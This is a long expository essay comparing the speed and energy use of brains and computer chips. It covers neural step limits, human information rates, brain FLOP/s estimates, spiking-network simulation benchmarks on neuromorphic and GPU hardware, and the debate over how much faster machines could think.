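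The brain may use far more energy moving signals than processing them. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs from the energy it uses to send out the result. The ratio is uncertain, and an earlier version of the calculation put it at just over 20. It also depends on what counts as computation. In the revised rodent budget, half the energy goes on the effects of spikes in receiving neurons, which another scientist might count as computation. If communication uses much more energy, that would favour local connections and few spikes. Engineers face a similar problem when moving data between chips.

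### Von Neumann's comparison

John von Neumann compared neurons with computer components in lectures he left unfinished at his death, which were published as a book in 1958. He took a neuron's reaction time to be the time it needs to recover fully after a spike, which he put at about 15 ms, longer than modern values. The signal itself crossed the synapse in one or two per cent of that time. *Von Neumann on the brain* gives his count of the components on each side.

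| | Neurons | Computers of the 1950s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 15 ms | 0.1 to 1 microsecond | computers, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume per component | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per component | 10⁻⁹ watts | about 0.1 watts for a transistor | neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Number of components | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | neurons, by 10⁶ |

Von Neumann divided neurons' advantage in size by their disadvantage in speed and concluded that they could perform about 10,000 times as many actions as artificial components in the same volume or for the same power. He inferred that a large, efficient nervous system will do as many things as possible at once, while a large, efficient computer will tend to do them one after another. But he added that parallel and serial processing are not freely interchangeable, because some operations depend on the results of others and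 serial machines need extra memory.

Von Neumann also estimated that a neural circuit is accurate only to about 1 per cent. Low accuracy is another reason for a brain to use short chains of steps, because errors can build up along a chain.

His prediction about nervous systems still looks right, but the one about computers depended on the bulky components of the 1950s. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, nearly as many as the brain has neurons, on a piece of silicon smaller than a playing card. Its clock cycle of about half a nanosecond is roughly 10 million times shorter than a neuron's recovery time, assuming a recovery time of 5 ms. A transistor does far less than a neuron, so similar counts do not imply similar computing power. But designers no longer have to choose between many components and fast ones, and the largest chips now also work in parallel.

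### The hundred-step argument

In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, used the slowness of neurons as evidence about how the brain must organise its work. Feldman summarises the argument in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986). People respond in a few hundred milliseconds in a wide range of tasks, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds to switch, so there is time for only about 100 neural steps in a row between seeing a picture and naming it. A conventional program that ran one instruction at a time at the speed of neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

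The figure of 100 steps is approximate. A 300 ms response has time for 100 steps of 3 ms or 30 steps of 10 ms, and signals to the muscles take up some of that time.

In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues found a tighter time limit for vision by showing people photographs for 20 ms each and asking whether they contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp recorded different activity for pictures with and without animals from about 150 ms after the picture appeared. If the signal passes through ten or so stages between the eye and the front of the brain, each stage has about 15 ms. Even at 50 spikes a second, a neuron fires only once every 20 ms, so most neurons in a stage can fire at most once before the next stage has to respond. The information must then lie largely in which neurons fire, and perhaps in which of them fire first. The brain responds differently to the two kinds of picture by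 150 ms, but it may take longer to recognise exactly what is in them.

A brain can't shorten every chain of steps by adding neurons. Feldman's example is a system with one neuron for each possible line between two points on the retina. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, so a detector for every pair would take about 10¹² neurons, ten times as many as he thought the brain has. The brain needs a method that takes few enough steps to finish in time without using more neurons than it has.

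The philosopher Ron Mallon objects in his lecture notes that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print" is one step for the user and many for the computer. The same problem arises with spikes. For the model neuron with a thousand inputs and a depth of 12, a sequence of 100 spikes corresponds to 1,200 steps of arithmetic, each depending on the one before. A program could therefore need far more than a hundred instructions in a row and still use the brain's method.

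Mallon also objects to using the argument against programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, because such programs can also run in parallel. The hundred-step limit rules out long serial programs as models of quick responses, whether they use symbols or artificial neurons.

Feldman states the rule only for simple behaviours. A person working on a proof for an hour has time for more than a million steps of 3 ms. Nobody knows how many of these steps depend on one another, but people can build on their intermediate results and write them down, as a language model does. The speed of picture recognition therefore sets no upper limit on the number of dependent steps in slower thought.

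### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister instead measure the speed of human behaviour by how much information it contains. They estimate how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. They express the result in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A good typist enters 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

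People also take in information slowly when they memorise it, so slow fingers do not explain the low figure. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first, and a record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits a second. Another, who memorised random binary digits for five minutes, reached 5 bits a second.

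Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, and that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million. The cells' rate is about 100 million times that of behaviour. They suggest that the brain works in two modes: an "outer" brain processes signals from the senses and to the muscles in parallel, while an "inner" brain uses the few bits that control behaviour and handles one thing at a time. They say that nobody has explained why the inner brain needs so many neurons.

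They also compare a person with a single neuron, which transmits about 10 bits a second at a few spikes a second and 2 bits per spike. This comparison depends on the neuron. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, a neuron in the cortex would transmit only about 0.3 bits a second.

The rates in their own table run from about 5 to 50 bits a second, including 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that there is a bottleneck but puts it at less than 50 bits a second. He writes for a brain-implant company, which has a commercial interest in how much information a brain can send. His upper figure nevertheless agrees with the table, and a factor of five makes little difference to a 100-million-fold gap.

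Some people object that they see a whole scene in rich detail. Zheng and Meister reply that sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the centre of gaze, and that people fill in the rest by moving their eyes. Another objection is that the brain may absorb much more without awareness. They respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to that environment. Learning that lines fall within a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. They also discuss one person who seemed able to memorise patterns of 10,000 random dots, which would require about 100 bits a second, but no later study has confirmed the case.

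The measure captures how quickly people take in or select information, and it is a poor guide to how much computation they perform. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits in 600 seconds, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, however many lines of play she has examined. The low information rate of behaviour is therefore weak evidence that thinking is simple or takes few steps, but stronger evidence that a brain with billions of parallel units still directs its actions through a low-capacity, largely serial channel.

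### How many operations a second?

Some researchers express the brain's capacity in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) to compare it with computers. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report to Open Philanthropy. He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

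His preferred method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Defensible assumptions give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low end comes from assuming 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike every ten seconds and one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse. The high end comes from assuming 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike a second and 100 operations each time, to allow for more detail at each synapse.

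Estimates that include the electrical behaviour of each cell are higher. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports that a standard detailed model takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s for each compartment, a small piece of a neuron that the model treats as a single unit. Modelling 86 billion neurons would therefore take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with one compartment per neuron, or about 10²⁰ with a thousand. Nobody has shown how much of this detail the brain needs in order to think.

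Carlsmith also checks the range by taking a program that can already do the job of part of the brain, such as some of the processing in the retina, and scaling up the computation it uses to the whole brain. He gives this check less weight because the program may not do everything the tissue does and the rest of the brain may work differently. Another check uses physics. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can perform a second. Carlsmith considers the physical argument persuasive but not conclusive. He also mentions estimates based on communication between neurons, but did not examine them closely.

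The estimates give amounts of computation that would probably be enough, and a more efficient method might need much less. They also assume that the computer has plenty of memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. An H100 comes close to Carlsmith's central figure for operations per second, but its 80 GB of memory is too small to store one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. It would also perform the operations in a very different order. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in steps of 5 ms, it performs 5 × 10¹² operations in parallel in each step and only 200 steps in sequence each second.

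## Simulations: how fast silicon runs models of neural tissue

Neuroscientists have compared the speed of chips and neurons directly by timing computer simulations of networks of neurons. The usual measure is the acceleration factor, the biological time a simulation covers divided by the real time it takes. A program that simulates 10 seconds of brain activity in 5 seconds has an acceleration factor of 2, and a factor below 1 means the simulation runs slower than the brain.

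### The simulation loop

Most large simulations use a simple model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a voltage that drifts towards a resting value and jumps up or down when a spike arrives. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets it. The program moves all the neurons forward together in time steps, usually of 0.1 milliseconds (ms). Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work into four phases:

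1. Each core updates its own neurons and notes which of them fire.
2. The cores gather the identities of these neurons into short lists.
3. The network sends the lists to the cores that store the affected synapses.
4. Those cores look up the synapses and add their weights to the inputs of the receiving neurons.

Spikes take time to travel in a brain, so the program stores each weight under the step at which it should take effect. With steps of 0.1 ms, a spike with a delay of 1.5 ms affects its target 15 steps later. But if the shortest delay is a single step, no core can safely begin the next step until it has received all the spikes from the previous one. Simulating one second of biological time then takes 10,000 steps, and the cores have to wait for one another at the end of each.

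At an acceleration factor of 1, a round can take up to 100 microseconds (µs). At a factor of 100, it can take at most 1 µs, and messages have to cross the machine within that time. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives the delay of an older InfiniBand network as 5 µs and that of a modern one as 0.5 µs. Starting each program on a GPU adds at least 2.5 µs. The simulator GeNN starts four programs per step, which limits it to a factor of about 10.

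### A square millimetre of cortex

Research groups compare their machines on a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, and draws on data from rats and cats. According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, this is the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance of connection between two neurons. In larger networks the number of synapses per neuron rises only a little, so memory needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

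The model needs little arithmetic. About 25 of its neurons fire in each step, and each spike goes to 3,880 synapses on average, so a step takes roughly 96,000 additions. It is harder to find those synapses in memory and get the spikes to them. *NeuroRing* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the benchmark to this large number of connections per neuron.

The table shows how the record has changed. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and IPUs are Graphcore's AI chips, which keep data in memory beside each core.

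| Machine | Year | Acceleration factor | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 servers with conventional processors | 2018 | 0.4 | about 3,900 W |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards of 48 chips | 2019 | 1 | about 580 W |
| 2 servers with 256 cores in total | 2022 | 1.9 | about 870 W |
| IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 2022 | 4 | about 1,090 W |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 3.7 | about 260 W |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 2023 | 20.4 | 929 W |
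| One Agilex 7 FPGA | 2024 | 1.3 | about 26 W |
| 4 Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 22.7 | about 287 W |

The approximate power figures are each machine's energy use divided by its running time. They are only roughly comparable, because some groups measured a whole computer at the wall socket, while the figure for the IPUs covers only the chips.

The speed records partly reflect how much work programmers have put into each machine's software. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, uses simple cores that run at only 200 megahertz, and its largest version has more than a million of them. In 2018 it ran the model 20 times slower than real time. A year later, *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) reported simulating 10 seconds of activity in exactly 10 seconds on the same type of chip. The team had divided the processing of spikes among more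 cores and chosen starting voltages that avoided a burst of firing in the first step.

### Why more chips stop helping

The four IPUs have 5,888 cores, so each core simulates about 13 neurons. When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the model over eight IPUs, the acceleration factor fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6. Halving the number of neurons on each core saved little time because updating them was already the shortest of the four phases. The spikes also had farther to travel.

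Dividing the work unevenly among threads also causes delays. Each core runs six threads, and a thread handles an average of 2.7 active synapses per step. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread handles about 18, and all the others have to wait for it to finish.

In *neuroAIx-Framework* (2023), Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues measured how much waiting for one another slows the 35 FPGA boards in their cluster. They cut the model from 77,169 neurons to 77, which left almost nothing to compute, but the acceleration factor rose only from 20.4 to 33.8. A single board, which did not have to wait for any others, ran the 77 neurons at a factor of 124. In another test, with 25 boards and no spikes, the messages that keep the boards in step added about 2.1 µs to each round, twice the total time available per round at a factor of 100.

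These measurements help explain why the ratio of clock cycles to neural delays is a poor guide to speed. The IPUs run at 1.85 gigahertz, so they go through about 9 million cycles in the 5 ms that a neuron might need to recover from a spike. The simulation divides those 5 ms into 50 time steps, and the IPUs take about 8,150 cycles to compute each one. All 50 steps therefore take about 400,000 cycles, which gives an acceleration factor of 23.

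Senk and colleagues think simulations 100 times faster than real time are plausible on FPGAs or SpiNNaker chips made with newer manufacturing technology. They expect conventional processors and GPUs to have difficulty reaching even 10 times real time without much better algorithms. Neuroscientists want the extra speed because learning takes hours or days, and a simulation has to compute that time in order. At the current record, a simulated day takes a little over an hour.

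### Circuits that imitate neurons

BrainScaleS, a family of machines developed at Heidelberg University, avoids the loop for most of its work. Each neuron has its own analogue circuit, whose voltage obeys the same kind of equation as a real neuron's. The circuits run continuously, without time steps, at a speed set by their electrical properties. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) points out that a larger network therefore takes no longer to run, if it fits on the hardware.

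The first version, BrainScaleS-1, typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes a single silicon wafer whose 384 chips together provide about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. *Design Space Exploration of Hardware Spiking Neurons for Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives a peak power of 2 kilowatts for each wafer module. BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) reports 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses per chip.

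The disadvantage is that a network cannot have more neurons or synapses than the machine has circuits for them. A digital core can update a thousand neurons in turn if the user accepts a lower speed, but, as Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) explain in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, these analogue circuits cannot be shared in this way. The wafer has only about a seventh of the synapses in the Potjans–Diesmann model, so its users ran a reduced version, and the table of records therefore omits the wafer. The full model would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips.

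Connecting so many chips is difficult because delays between them matter more as the circuits get faster. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes a board that links up to 12 chips, with a delay of less than 1.3 µs from a neuron to a synapse on another chip. At 1,000 times biological speed, this corresponds to 1.3 ms in a brain, which is close to the natural delay at a synapse. At 10,000 times biological speed, it would correspond to 13 ms, which is about as long as a signal takes to travel between the two halves of the brain and far too long for connections between neighbouring neurons.

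SpiNNaker's designers face a similar limit with digital chips. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) says that the only limit on the size of the grid of chips is the longest delay users will accept.

### Whole brains

Simulations as large as an animal's cortex or a human brain have run slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) collects results from older supercomputers, including the first two in this table. The third comes from *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022).

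| Scale | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Machine | Average firing rate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 8 million | 6,300 | 4,096 processors | 1 per second | 0.1 |
| Cat cortex | 1.6 billion | about 550 | 147,456 processors | 1 per second | about 0.0016 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | about 560 | 14,012 GPUs | 7 per second | about 0.015 |

The human-scale model took 65 seconds to simulate one second. Its neurons fired about 40 times as often as Lennie's energy estimate allows for the human cortex, so with a more realistic firing rate it would have fewer spikes to deliver and might run faster. However, each neuron had only about a seventh as many synapses as in the Potjans–Diesmann model.

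Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, using 18,432 nodes and 11.2 million cores. They report that the computation took about 2,900 seconds but not how much biological time it covered, so the acceleration factor is unknown. In scaling tests, when they increased both the model and the number of nodes by a factor of 128, the main simulation kept 91 per cent of its efficiency, so a larger brain need not run much slower if the machine grows with it.

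Long connections make it easier to send spikes during computation. In the model, a spike takes 76 steps on average to reach neurons handled by other parts of the machine, so the program can send most spikes while the cores are still computing. Spreading the whole-brain model over four times as many nodes made it nearly 3.8 times as fast. But with a model of half the brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the nodes no longer had enough computation to fill the time spent on messages.

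The main obstacle at this scale is the number of neurons per core, which is about 7,700 on LineShine and 13 on the IPUs. A machine with four IPUs for every 77,169 neurons would need about 4.5 million IPUs to simulate a human brain. At the power measured for the small model, they would use around 320 megawatts, not counting the network between them. The machine would reach a factor of 23 only if that network added no delay.

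### How much detail to simulate

All these acceleration factors depend on how closely the program imitates a neuron. Feng and colleagues cite a far more detailed simulation of a mouse cortex, which used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate 9 million neurons, or about 62 per node. LineShine handled 4.7 million simple neurons per node, although its nodes are much more powerful. The microcircuit benchmark and CerebroSim also keep the strength of every synapse fixed, whereas a brain learns partly by changing it. Senk and colleagues expect simulations to run slower once they include such changes.

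These measurements don't set an upper limit on the speed of machines. Small research groups obtained most of them on hardware designed for other purposes, and dedicated circuits such as BrainScaleS can run much faster, at least for small networks. A program may also do the same job without simulating every neuron. Senk and colleagues note that equations for whole groups of neurons can reproduce the average activity in the Potjans–Diesmann model and how much it varies. This is limited evidence about thinking, because the model performs no task and the equations predict only statistics. However, a language model produces useful answers without simulating spikes.

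## Arguments that machines will think thousands of times faster

The fastest digital simulation of a square millimetre of cortex runs about 23 times faster than the real tissue. But several writers expect machines to think ten thousand or even a million times faster than people. They base this on the speed of individual components, which differs far more between chips and brains.

### From a million to ten thousand

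In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a brain could in principle run a million times faster, based partly on how much heat synapses produce. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *True Sources of Disagreement*, he estimates that one operation at a synapse produces about a million times the theoretical minimum heat for an operation on one bit. A brain that came close to that minimum could therefore do a million times as much per second without getting any hotter.

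If anything, a million is too low. If a 20-watt brain handles 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second, the high end of Carlsmith's range, each arrival uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 7 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. But imitating an arrival might take hundreds of bit operations. The commenter adds that the minimum applies only to operations that erase information, since reversible ones can in theory use almost no energy. Today's chips are also far from the limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, more than 200 million times the minimum for one bit. The heat argument is therefore about what physics allows and can't be used to judge current machines.

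Yudkowsky also suspected that the brain uses much of its parallelism only to make up for its slow parts, by looking up stored answers that it has no time to work out. If so, a fast serial machine might need less total computation than a brain to think as well. *New report*, his 2013 announcement of a longer study, lists among its topics how the returns on speed, or "serial causal depth", differ from the returns on parallelism.

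The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the usual name, "speed superintelligence", to a system that can do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, reports his estimates that electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons (a 2 GHz clock against a peak firing rate of 200 spikes a second) and that their signals travel about two million times faster (the speed of light against the 120 metres per second of a fast axon). A designer could also use the faster signals to build a larger machine, because in 5 milliseconds a signal covers 60 centimetres in a fast axon but 1,500 kilometres at the speed of light.

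*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind, a whole brain emulation, which is a program that reproduces a brain closely enough to behave like it. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen. A teacup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed. The passage assumes these speeds rather than deriving them from the hardware.

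Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares do derive a factor in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They take a transistor that switches a billion times a second and an unusually fast neuron that fires a hundred times a second. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike:

1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

From this they conclude that a machine on modern hardware could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person.

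### What the allowance of 1,000 covers

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that the 1,000 refers to operations in series. Hundreds of transistors might hold the state of one neuron, and all of them might have to change 1,000 times in a row for each spike. The supplement's example is a pulse whose strength changes at 999 places along its route, with each change depending on the ones before. Many readers took the 1,000 as an estimate of all the transistor activity needed to imitate a neuron, which would be far too low, since even one 16-bit multiplication involves thousands of gates.

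The supplement presents the factor as a claim about what is physically possible, and explicitly does not predict how much computation it would take to simulate a neuron in chemical detail. It starts from a naive model in which every neuron is either firing or silent. Engineers could store the pattern of firing in transistors and wire the rules for the next pattern directly into the chip, which would then run at transistor speed. The supplement acknowledges that such a device would probably be too crude to think like a brain, and that it couldn't learn because its rules would be fixed. The allowance of 1,000 is meant to make up for the missing detail.

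Whether 1,000 clock cycles is a generous allowance depends on the model of the neuron. The simple model neuron with a thousand inputs needs 12 arithmetic steps in a row, which take roughly 100 cycles at about eight cycles per step. But real neurons change continuously, and simulations usually update them every 0.1 ms. A neuron that fires every 10 ms therefore needs 100 updates between spikes, which leaves only ten cycles for each. Computing the updates one after another would use up the allowance even for a simple neuron, and a model with more electrical detail would exceed it many times over.

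A designer can save some of those cycles. Between incoming spikes, the voltage of a simple neuron drifts by a fixed linear rule, so a circuit can calculate a later voltage in one step, as with the bank balance. A signal can also pass through ten or more gates within one clock cycle, so 1,000 cycles leave time for at least 10,000 gates in series. Scientists do not agree on how much circuitry it takes to decide whether a neuron should fire, as the supplement notes. Its prediction that the shortest chain won't need much more than 1,000 switches is a judgement, though a reasonable one for purpose-built hardware.

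The firing rate is also an awkward measure of a neuron's speed. At the average of 0.16 spikes a second that Lennie estimated for the human cortex, the same formula gives a factor of 6 million, but a brain isn't slower because its neurons fire less often. The relevant quantity is the delay between a spike in one neuron and a spike in the next, which is perhaps 3 to 10 ms. If a machine takes 1,000 cycles of a 1 GHz clock for each such step, the factor is between 3,000 and 10,000.

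### Erdil's 50 tokens a second

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) had already objected to comparing clock rates with neurons' firing rates. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but the chip does no useful computation in that time. An A100 needs about 30 cycles to reach its nearest fast memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next level. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds (µs), or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic units takes at least 100 µs.

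Erdil then counts how many multiplications have to wait for one another. A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in a row:

200 × 100 µs = 20 ms per token, or 50 tokens per second

The chip can serve many requests during those 20 ms, but each answer still advances by one token.

Some services have since exceeded Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens a second. He reported in 2025 that the fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs had reached about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B and 400 for Llama 3 8B. His estimate was low as an upper limit because it assumed that operators want to use their chips efficiently. If each multiplication takes the minimum of 4.5 µs, 200 of them take 0.9 ms, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second before counting the time to read memory or exchange results. Ordinary services still run close to his estimate because operators share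 each chip among many users.

Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, made a calculation that suggests how much a very fast service might cost. Halving each matrix multiplication along all three of its dimensions lets eight times as many GPUs share it. Each GPU then has an eighth of the arithmetic to do but a quarter of the data to move. If moving data limits the speed, the multiplication finishes in a quarter of the time and costs twice as much. Repeating this until the answer came 10,000 times sooner would take a million times as many GPUs and cost 100 times as much per token. But the calculation ignores the fixed delay of each message between GPUs, which Erdil found soon stops extra GPUs from helping.

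### Comparing total operations instead

Erdil proposes comparing total arithmetic per second. He puts the brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the same as an H100. A forward pass of a leading model in 2024 took 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP, so a brain had enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. In his view, the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

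Erdil's main reason is that tokens differ in quality. A program that picks words at random can write extremely fast, and GPT-3.5 wrote faster than the larger GPT-4, yet he would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a difficult task. Developers can improve quality by using more computation, so he considers FLOP a better measure of how much thinking a system does. By this measure, all 8 billion people together perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and he would call AI systems' collective thinking faster in an important sense only if they exceeded that by orders of magnitude.

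Max H, a commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, replies that the two FLOP/s figures measure different things. A chip's figure is the amount of arithmetic a user can get from it, while the brain's is an estimate of the computation happening inside it. A program might reach the same conclusions as a brain with far less arithmetic. Erdil answers that the amount of computation needed today still matters, even if better software may later reduce it.

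A count of total operations also leaves out the order in which they must happen. A forward pass of Gemma 3 27B has a chain of up to 11,662 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If one neuron can do 12 of these steps before it fires, the pass takes about 970 spikes in a row. At 5 ms per spike, a brain would need almost 5 seconds per token, so it could not write thousands of tokens a second this way, whatever its total capacity.

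### Power density

Max H also defends the clock-rate comparison with an argument from power density, which assumes that someone has already worked out how to run the brain's important computations on a chip. A fixed circuit with a clock 1,000 times slower takes exactly 1,000 times as long to produce its results, and a faster clock needs more power. Power density is therefore a rough measure of how hard a designer is driving the hardware. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. The brain gives off about 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The chip's figure is 100,000 times higher, and Max H infers that the brain's computations could run many orders of magnitude faster in silicon.

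The ratio depends on measuring only the silicon. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts in a case of roughly 150 litres, because the chips need cooling, power supplies and wiring. That is about 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, only seven times the brain's figure. The server also does about a twentieth as many operations per litre as the brain, if the brain does 10¹⁵ a second in one litre. Engineers could pack chips more tightly. Gwern quotes the programmer John Carmack, who imagines a computer that gives off a gigawatt in a swimming pool of circulating coolant. But cooling chips packed that tightly is a separate problem from finding a circuit that can do a neuron's work.

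Max H attributes the brain's slowness to the limits of biology and evolution. Jacob Cannell, another writer on the forum where Erdil published his post, disagrees. He thinks the brain is slow because it has only about 20 watts, and that a very large, slow memory makes the best use of so little power. The evidence from chip design favours Cannell, since circuits that work side by side at a lower voltage also use less energy per result. But his view is compatible with much faster machines, because a data centre with megawatts of power need not make the same compromise as an animal limited by the food it can find.

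### A circuit for every connection

One commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, proposed removing the GPU's delays with dedicated hardware. Just as the brain has separate physical machinery for each synapse, a chip could have a separate multiplier for each weight in a network, so it would never have to fetch weights from memory. The engineer puts the brain's working rate at 1 to 2 kilohertz and concludes that such hardware, at the H100's clock rate, would run a network one to two million times faster than the brain.

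The engineer counts about 564,000 multipliers in an H100, so a machine with one multiplier for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take the area of 310,000 H100s. The true number is probably twice that. An H100 performs almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at about 1.75 GHz, and each multiplier does a multiplication and an addition per cycle, which implies only about 280,000 multipliers. At 700 watts per chip, a machine of 620,000 chips would draw about 430 megawatts with every multiplier busy. A single answer would use only one layer at a time, so the operator would have to keep the other layers busy with other users' requests.

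Erdil objected that distance would slow such a machine down. A network with 10¹⁵ multipliers, perhaps enough for a human-level system, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 µs to cross a kilometre, so a clock signal for the whole machine could not exceed about 300 kilohertz, which is 300 times the brain's rate rather than a million times.

The engineer answered that no single clock has to reach every part. The machine could consist of about 10,000 chips connected by optical links, with each group of chips computing one layer. Erdil pointed out that a signal would still need more clock cycles to travel between regions, which would lengthen the time per token in much the same way.

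Each of these arguments is partly right. If the 2 square kilometres of chips were divided among 200 layers, each layer would fill a square 100 metres wide. Light crosses that distance in a third of a microsecond, so the machine could complete a layer about 3,000 times faster than a brain that takes a millisecond per layer. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances but make the chips harder to cool.

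A millionfold speed-up is much closer to the limits of hardware. The engineer supposes that a human reaction taking 300 ms passes through 187 layers of neurons. A machine a million times faster would have 300 nanoseconds for the same response, or about 1.6 nanoseconds per layer. If each layer takes ten clock cycles, the clock has to run at 6.25 GHz, which is only slightly above the fastest desktop chips. But each layer would also have to fit within the distance light travels in 1.6 nanoseconds, which is less than half a metre.

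The engineer did not expect anyone to build such hardware, because the same silicon and power bring in more money when used for slower machines that share their circuits. Willison reports that the Canadian start-up Taalas has built a less extreme version, a custom chip for Llama 3.1 8B that generates 17,000 tokens a second. That is over 40 times the best GPU speed that Erdil reported for a model of that size. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the chip is much better evidence that hardware can avoid the GPU's delays than that a leading model could run as fast.

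### Five ratios

The next table compares the brain with an H100 or a similar chip. In the row for words, the figure for the brain is the speed of ordinary speech, about 160 words a minute. Zheng and Meister's fast typist types 120. The figure for the machine is based on Llama 3 70B, which produces 150 tokens a second running on several GPUs, with four tokens counted as three words.

| Comparison | Brain or person | Chip | Chip divided by brain | What the ratio supports |
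|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate and firing rate | 100 per second | 2 billion per second | 20 million | A chip's parts change state much sooner than a neuron |
| The same, with 1,000 cycles per spike | 100 per second | 2 million per second | 20,000 | Purpose-built circuits might run a brain's method thousands of times faster |
| Words produced | 2.7 per second | about 110 per second | about 40 | Current models write much faster than people talk |
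| FLOP/s | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | 1 | One chip can do about as much arithmetic as one brain |
| FLOP/s per watt | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1/35 | The brain gets more computation from the same power |

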